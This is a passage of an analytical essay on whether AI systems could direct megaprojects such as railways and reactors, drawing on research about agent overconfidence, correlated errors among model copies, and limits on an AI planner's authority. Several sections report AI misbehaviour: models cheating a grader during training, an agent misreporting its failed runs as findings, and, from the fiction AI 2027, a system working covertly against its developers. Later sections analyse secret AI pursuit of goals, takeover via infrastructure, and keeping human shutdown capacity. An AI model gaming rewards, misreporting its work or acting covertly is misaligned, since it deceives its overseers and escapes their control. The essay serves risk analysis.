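*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in records of AI agents working in teams. A little over 40 percent of the failures came from flaws in how people had designed the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About a third came from poor coordination, as when one agent withheld information that another needed or ignored what it was told. Most of the rest came from weak checking of the result.

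The teams in that study used models that are now far out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer elementary mistakes. The study's categories of failure are still more applicable than its percentages. For example, Carlini's agents overwrote one another's work on the compiler, and Carlini fixed this by reorganising the work while keeping the same model.

### Do models show the planning fallacy?

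An AI system that underestimated its own tasks, as people tend to, would produce optimistic plans even if it had no motive to mislead. Researchers have tested the related question of whether models can predict their own success.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they progressed. Some models, but not all, became more realistic after being shown their earlier failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a success rate of 77 percent.

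An agent like that managing a project would expect about eight out of ten such tasks to succeed, but only about two would. Its sponsor could correct the forecast as they would a human planner's, by replacing the agent's confidence with its past success rate. This should be easier for AI than for railways, since an agent can build a record of a thousand tasks in a day.

There is little evidence on whether AI systems underestimate time or cost, which is a separate question from whether they are overconfident about success. They might even overestimate time, because models learn how long work takes mostly from what people have written about human work, and an agent may finish a job several times faster than a person. Epoch's October test contains one clear case of underestimation. GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment and set the computing budget for each run too low, so 22 percent of the runs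 returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. One case can't establish a bias, but misreading the failures is more worrying than setting the budget too low, because a manager who misreads the cause of a failure can't correct the plan.

A proper test would take little extra work, because METR already makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate each model. Before each run, METR could ask the agent how much time and computing the run would take. It could then calculate the ratio of actual to estimated use, as researchers do for the costs of dams and railways, and show the agent its own record to see whether its next estimates improved.

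No one has independently tested AI forecasts for large physical projects. Companies such as nPlan, in London, sell forecasts based on machine learning from past construction schedules, but a vendor's account of its own accuracy is weak evidence. In a good test, an outside body would record the forecasts before construction or weapons development began, then compare them with the final cost and with a simple reference class forecast. The results would take years. Testing on finished projects is quicker but unreliable for language models, because their training data may include the outcomes. If a model were asked to forecast the cost of Edinburgh's tram as if it were 2007, its training data would probably include how the project turned out.

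### From software to physical projects

No publicly known physical megaproject has been planned and directed mainly by AI. People still direct the construction of even AI data centres, whose owners have the best access to the technology. The case for AI direction therefore depends on how much AI's results in software carry over to physical projects.

The compiler was a favourable test. The C language has a written standard, engineers had spent decades writing tests for it, and the agents could get the right answer from GCC whenever they were stuck. Carlini's agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions at an average cost of about $10 each, and a bad change took seconds to undo. Someone planning a railway has no finished copy of it to compare with, and the ground may differ from the survey. Large projects can also allow far fewer attempts: the designers of the Soviet N1 rocket had only four flights.

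Software projects can lack these advantages too. A faster programmer would have helped Canada's Phoenix pay system only if somebody had first worked out what the pay rules required. But some work on physical projects can be checked automatically, as a compiler checks code. A computer can check whether two pipes in a drawing collide, or whether a schedule has a crew working in a room before it is built, so agents should do well at such jobs.

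Savings from office work alone would be modest. In New York, outside firms' fees for design and management added 21 percent to construction costs. Halving those fees would cut the combined bill by about 9 percent. Better decisions, such as building smaller stations, could save much more, but deciding how large a station needs to be takes judgment, and no automatic test can check the answer.

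## Whether AI direction would meet the conditions that made plans hold

Large plans have held best under nine conditions: honest forecasts, proven technology, repeated units, loosely linked parts, several routes to the goal, spare money and time, leaders with authority to change course, experienced teams, and consent from the outsiders who control land, permits, supplies and the law. No project needs all nine. The Manhattan Project made up for unproven technology with parallel routes and almost unlimited money, and a solar farm has so many identical units that it hardly needs a second route. AI direction would make some of these conditions easier to meet and leave others much as they are.

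### Two views of AI-directed building

The boldest published forecasts are about speed. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, describe a first stage in which AI systems direct human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that the systems can advise them in real time. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move to manual jobs, then round down. The low ends of their ranges would give about 5 and the high ends about 15. Even 5 may be too high, because doubling the number of workers would double output only if machines and materials doubled too. They estimate that once robots replace the workers, the number of robots could at first double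 in about a year, compared with six years for the latest doubling. They call the paper a rough research note.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time by another method. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings it holds. If robots can replace workers, the economy can make all its own inputs, and a method devised by John von Neumann can be used to calculate its maximum growth rate. People now consume about four fifths of what they produce. An economy that reinvested as much as possible could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once Binder allows for construction time. Growth would be slower at first, and total production would take several years to double.

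In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments create special economic zones in 2028 where an AI system acts as central planner and officials waive red tape. The system directs human builders through phones and glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. That is faster than Davidson and Hadshar expect, since they think producing millions of robots would take years even after someone had perfected one.

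The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People have gained that ability mostly through better tools and knowledge.

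Both sides have since adjusted their positions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break, such as AI beginning to improve itself rapidly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to set the pace, but they want to reform such bottlenecks. For example, they ask whether clinical trials that hold up new drugs could be faster.

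The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70 and 90 percent. These grades are weak evidence about building, because they mostly measure AI itself and the robot factories were not due before 2028. One prediction did concern a state's ability to organise something very large. The scenario predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and given them priority for computing power, but the three forecasters think this has not happened.

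*AI 2040*, a newer scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Even so, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Neither side's best argument settles the matter. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. Conversely, a reader who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but not how likely it was. Binder's calculation also assumes competent planning. If each one-year doubling took 18 months, six years would bring four doublings instead of six, and output would grow 16-fold instead of 64-fold. That would still be extraordinary growth, but its size depends heavily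 on whether the plans hold.

### Honest forecasts

An AI planner could compare a new project with every finished project on record before giving an estimate. Sponsors could also show the same plan to fresh copies of the system without revealing which answer they wanted. The American transit planners who "cooked" their forecasts lacked this protection because they knew what their superiors hoped to hear.

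The protection disappears if the promoter runs the system. A promoter could keep asking for new forecasts until one cleared the funding threshold. Producing them would take a team of human consultants months, but an AI system perhaps an afternoon.

Training could cause a similar problem without any dishonest promoter. People approve a plan years before anyone knows its final cost, so it is much easier to train a system on whether people like its plans than on whether the plans work. The system may then learn to write plans that appeal to people, whether or not they would work. *AI 2027* describes a fictional system that develops this bias and cites a real case in which OpenAI's models cheated a grading system during training and included the phrase "let's hack" in their written reasoning.

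Records of past projects can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it on hospital records, but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A cost model could have the same flaw if it were trained on the number of claims contractors had filed, since many claims arise only after a project is in trouble.

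*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some things may be unpredictable for any planner because of chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. If errors doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too.

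This limit matters less for construction than it first appears. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and a builder can plan for 60 days of rain a year without knowing which days. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a capable system would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable events. The soft ground under Second Avenue wasn't chaotic, either, and more boreholes might have revealed it.

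Political decisions are harder to plan around. No choice of route or contractor would have protected HS2 from the cancellation of its northern section. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance already accounts for most of the remaining error. That prediction has not been tested on AI as capable as the scenarios assume, but a planner would be unwise to commit to ten years of construction on the assumption that it is wrong.

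AI could produce more honest forecasts than people do if an independent body ran the system and checked its forecasts against final costs. A system run by a project's promoter and trained to please its users could produce worse forecasts than people do.

### Choosing among a thousand plans

An AI system can write and price far more plans than a human team can, which makes the selection effect in the earlier ten-project example much stronger. Every project in that example really cost 100, and the estimating errors had a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of ten estimates was on average about 1.5 standard deviations too low, which led to a 45 percent overrun. The lowest of 1,000 estimates would be on average about 3.2 standard deviations too low, or about 35, and the project would overrun by 184 percent.

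These figures apply when all the plans are equally good, in which case comparing the plans is pointless. In the last two columns of the table, the true costs vary too, with the same standard deviation of 20.

| Plans compared | Average error in the lowest estimate, equal plans | Lowest estimate, equal plans | Lowest estimate, true costs vary | True cost of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 69 | 56 | 78 |
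| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 50 | 29 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 35 | 8 | 54 |

Searching more widely does find a better plan. The plan chosen from 1,000 actually costs 54, compared with 78 for the plan chosen from ten. But its estimated cost is 8, which no sponsor should believe. Smith and Winkler's correction, which here moves each estimate halfway to 100, raises the 8 to the true cost of 54.

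The correction works only if the planner knows how unreliable its estimates are, and AI agents have tended to be overconfident. If the planner thought its errors had a standard deviation of 10 when it was actually 20, it would move each estimate only a fifth of the way. Choosing among ten plans, it would expect a cost of 65 and pay 78, an overrun of 20 percent. The overrun grows with the number of plans it compares. With 1,000 plans, it would expect 27 and pay 54, an overrun of about 100 percent.

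The correction also does nothing about plans that look cheap because they leave something out. If one plan in a hundred omits a major item, such as the power connection, a set of ten has about a 10 percent chance of containing such a plan. A set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain several, and one of them may well rank first. The planner should therefore check the winning plan more thoroughly than the rest, preferably with a separate system that did not help write it.

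In practice the effect would often be smaller than in the table. A thousand versions of one railway would share most of their costs, so an error in the price of steel would raise or lower all their estimates together. If half the variance of the errors were shared in this way, the lowest estimate among 1,000 equally good plans would average 54 rather than 35, and the overrun would be 85 percent. Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate would neither reduce nor increase the shared error.

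### Technology, repetition and linked parts

Simulation should help an AI planner find out which technologies are ready. The planner could test a design against thousands of simulated faults before anyone ordered parts. But a simulation contains only what its makers know, and it doesn't make physical tests any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through practice, but that took more than two decades because their mistakes could hurt people.

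Whether AI direction meets this condition depends on what the planner chooses to build. Binder's calculation is based on methods that American factories already used in 2017. The factories in *AI 2027* follow designs generations ahead of existing ones and expand at full speed from the start. GAO has found that combining new designs with full-speed expansion leads to redesign. A far more intelligent designer may make fewer mistakes, as *AI 2027* argues, but the N1 rocket's designers were also among the best in the world and could not make up for a missing test stand.

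AI direction of megaprojects is itself an unproven technology. By GAO's standard it would be immature until someone had demonstrated it on a real building site, so a sponsor would want to try it on one station before using it on a whole railway.

Repetition depends more on the project than on the planner. An AI system could look for ways to divide a project into standard units and resist requests for exceptions, such as the different layouts of New York's three new stations. But it would also make custom design much cheaper, and clients accept standard products partly because custom design is expensive. They might then ask for more variety, which construction crews would still have to build. Robots and data halls already meet the condition of repetition, but the power supply, land and water that serve them do not.

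The case for AI direction is stronger where a project's parts depend closely on one another. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that an AI system could follow everyone working on a complicated project and adjust the plan as they work. The Second Avenue contractors had no such help. Adjusting the plan this way would also address much of Suchman's worry about plans made at a distance.

A planner that can track more dependencies may also create more of them. Scheduling a delivery to arrive an hour before the crew needs it removes the need to pay for a warehouse, but a blocked road then stops the site. The planner also becomes a shared dependency itself. In the simulated IT project with 300 components, the worst faults came from a component that 75 others relied on, and if an AI system directed the project, all 300 would rely on it.

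Narayanan and Kapoor list established ways to limit such damage, including circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and rules that give each part access only to what it needs. With these safeguards, AI direction would probably work better than human direction on projects that are unavoidably complicated, but without them it could turn many small independent failures into a few very large ones.

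### Copies on parallel routes

A sponsor who wants five designs for a reactor usually has to find five teams. With AI, the sponsor could run five copies of the same system, or 5,000. This makes designing several reactors in parallel much cheaper, though building full-scale plants would cost as much as before.

The trouble is that copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5, in which the agent always failed on about a third of the longer tasks, are an example. Asking more copies for an estimate therefore adds less information than it seems to. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (rho), the average of n copies is only as accurate as the average of

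n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two, and adding another million copies would not raise that number.

Checking has the same weakness. If one reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors in a set of drawings, a second, independent reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the share that gets through to 1 percent. If the second reviewer is instead a copy of the first and misses 70 percent of the errors the first one missed, 7 percent get through.

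AI's ability to share lessons immediately is an advantage, but it can make the routes even less independent. Thermal diffusion survived after the Manhattan Project rejected it early on because the Navy kept studying it. AI copies with a common memory might all have dropped it on the same day. In *AI 2027*, 400,000 copies share a memory bank and work almost as a single mind, which would make coordination much easier but leave them less likely to keep working on unpopular ideas.

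A sponsor could reduce the risk of shared errors by using systems from several companies, giving them different starting assumptions and withholding some of their results from one another until each had made progress. But systems from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they would still share some errors. The best protection is to choose physically different routes, like the uranium and plutonium routes to the atomic bomb. AI would make it much cheaper to explore such routes on paper, but 5,000 copies of one system would still be less safe than a handful of independent teams.

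### Money, time and authority

AI could free money for reserves by cutting the cost of design and management, and Binder expects investors to invest heavily in automated industry. But Binder also expects them to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive. A project priced before such a boom would go over budget even if its planner had made no other mistake. A system told to find the cheapest plan will also tend to remove spare time and money, possibly before anything else, because both look like waste until something goes wrong.

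Faster planning saves limited time because it shortens only one stage of a project. A ten-year project might spend three years on design, two waiting for permits and five on construction. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the project would still take 7.3 years. If AI-directed crews also built twice as fast, it would take 4.8 years, and waiting for permits would account for about 40 percent of that.

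Responding to a similar objection, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because those freed from the other tasks could help with that one. This is right for work that many people can do at once, but not for steps that must happen in sequence, because adding people doesn't shorten a year-long test.

Forecasters easily overlook such steps. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that until recently their model of AI progress left out the time needed to retrain a system after each improvement in method. Halstead now also gives a 25 percent chance that unforeseen steps would make the period of fastest progress last at least six months. Since people who study AI full time missed a step in AI research, someone forecasting a robot economy has probably missed several.

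The sponsor therefore still decides whether to hold reserves and set realistic dates. AI would help most by showing what each month of slack is worth, and the sponsor could instruct it never to use the reserve without permission.

It is harder to decide how much authority an AI system should have to change course. The system could revise a plan every day, and it need not have a career or reputation tied to the old one. It could combine routes as Groves did, but only if it had the same power to move money, staff and materials. Having to ask a committee before each change would remove much of its speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who must approve every action either end up approving actions without scrutiny or lose out to less careful competitors.

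They recommend forms of control between those extremes, such as audits, monitoring and actions that people can reverse. On a building site, the system might freely change the order of work but need human approval to pour concrete or sign a contract. This would give it enough authority to handle most daily problems. People would still make the kind of decisions that ruined the Phoenix pay system, such as whether to launch without a proper trial.

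### Experience

When a human megaproject ends, its team usually scatters, and the next city to build a metro starts with people who have never built one. AI systems could keep what they had learned and pass it to every other site. Suppose 20 countries each build eight identical reactors, and the cost of a reactor falls 20 percent each time the number built doubles. If each country learns only from its own reactors, its eighth costs 51 percent as much as its first. If the countries share everything they learn, the 160 reactors amount to 7.3 doublings, and the last ones cost about 20 percent as much as the first.

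That is close to the best possible case. All 20 countries would still pay full price for their first reactors if they built them at the same time, and different regulators would demand different designs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations don't write down much of what they know and have reasons not to share the rest. A contractor whose profit depends on knowing how to pour a difficult foundation is unlikely to share that knowledge with a system that will also advise its rivals. A system that misread one failure, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's test, could also repeat the mistake at every site.

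No AI system has yet directed a megaproject, so the first AI-directed projects would depend on experienced people. By the tenth project, AI could have an advantage that no human organisation has matched, provided somebody recorded what went wrong and let the system learn from it.

### Outside consent

AI can help with much of the work of getting permission, such as drafting applications, comparing thousands of routes to find one that disturbs fewer people, and answering objections quickly. Kapoor and colleagues are right that many of the rules that cause delays can change.

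But an application that takes a day to write may still spend two years in a queue, and some objectors will refuse however good the plan is. Lordstown, for example, banned new data centres for reasons other than the quality of the proposals. Refusals can also rest on private wishes that a planner can't look up. A reader commented on the podcast page for Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026) that a powerful AI system might learn everything a carpenter knows about making a chair, but would still have to find out what the carpenter wanted, which people have reasons to conceal in a negotiation. Sensors may gradually capture Scott's *mētis*, the knowledge of how to do things, but they would reveal much less about what people would accept.

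Binder thinks refusals could not stop an industrial explosion, because some government would always want the profits: "Someone would say yes." The summary of his interview in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* adds that output could double roughly yearly even under heavy regulation. This is plausible for the world economy, but a particular project needs consent from particular people. A railway from London to Manchester, for example, cannot move to a country with looser planning law.

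*AI 2027* describes special zones where projects can go ahead without red tape. On the Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. Such governments may well build faster. But a zone with a central planner, no red tape, great faith in the design and no effective opposition resembles the conditions that Scott says lead to disaster. In his cases, the objections that officials overrode often contained facts the plan had missed.

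Of the nine conditions, AI direction would help least with outside consent. Governments could choose to decide faster, but that choice does not depend on the planner's intelligence.

### Acting against people's wishes

The projects discussed so far all had open approval. An AI system that pursued a large goal against people's wishes would not have that approval, and it would usually also lack a budget and the chance to test anything openly. The Manhattan Project shows that a large undertaking can be carried out in secret, but a government paid for it, supplied the land and gave it priority for materials. The AI system would have to obtain money, land and materials without revealing its purpose. If its plan required 200 dealings with outsiders, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposure, the plan would have about a 13 percent chance of staying hidden.

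Exposure helps only if somebody acts on it. In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs that their company's AI system is working against them, and a memo about it reaches the press. The committee in charge votes 6 to 4 to keep using the system. The system's successor then gains money, factories and willing workers by being useful, and harms people only when it no longer needs them. The story is fiction and assumes abilities that no system has shown, but it illustrates a real problem with relying on the distinction between approved and unapproved action. A system could obtain approval for a project while concealing what it would later do with the result. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure.

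The difficulty of megaprojects therefore gives some protection against an AI system that has to build in secret, but much less against one that people have put in charge of building. In the second case, the sponsor needs to be able to withdraw its consent partway through, which means keeping people and equipment that can run or shut down the site without the system.

### Harm without a megaproject

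The record of overruns gives even less reason to expect smaller harmful projects to fail. Causing damage often takes fewer steps than building something, so a harmful project need not involve thousands of workers, years of permits or a billion dollars. A project without these would avoid most of the conditions that make large plans fail.

An AI-directed project also need not meet a forecast. A cost ratio above 4, like the Manhattan Project's, is a serious failure for a finance ministry, but it matters little to someone who has the money and cares only about the goal.

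The system also does not have to succeed at the first attempt. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. That is true only if nobody reacts to the failures. If each failure has a 30 percent chance of provoking a response that ends the attempts, the chance of eventual success falls to 15 percent, however many attempts the system would make. With a 60 percent chance of such a response, it falls to 8 percent.

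The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people notice failed attempts and can recover from partial ones. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks, and that making AI systems share human goals is only part of the answer. Resilience is also limited, because a first attempt could succeed before anyone had a failure to learn from.
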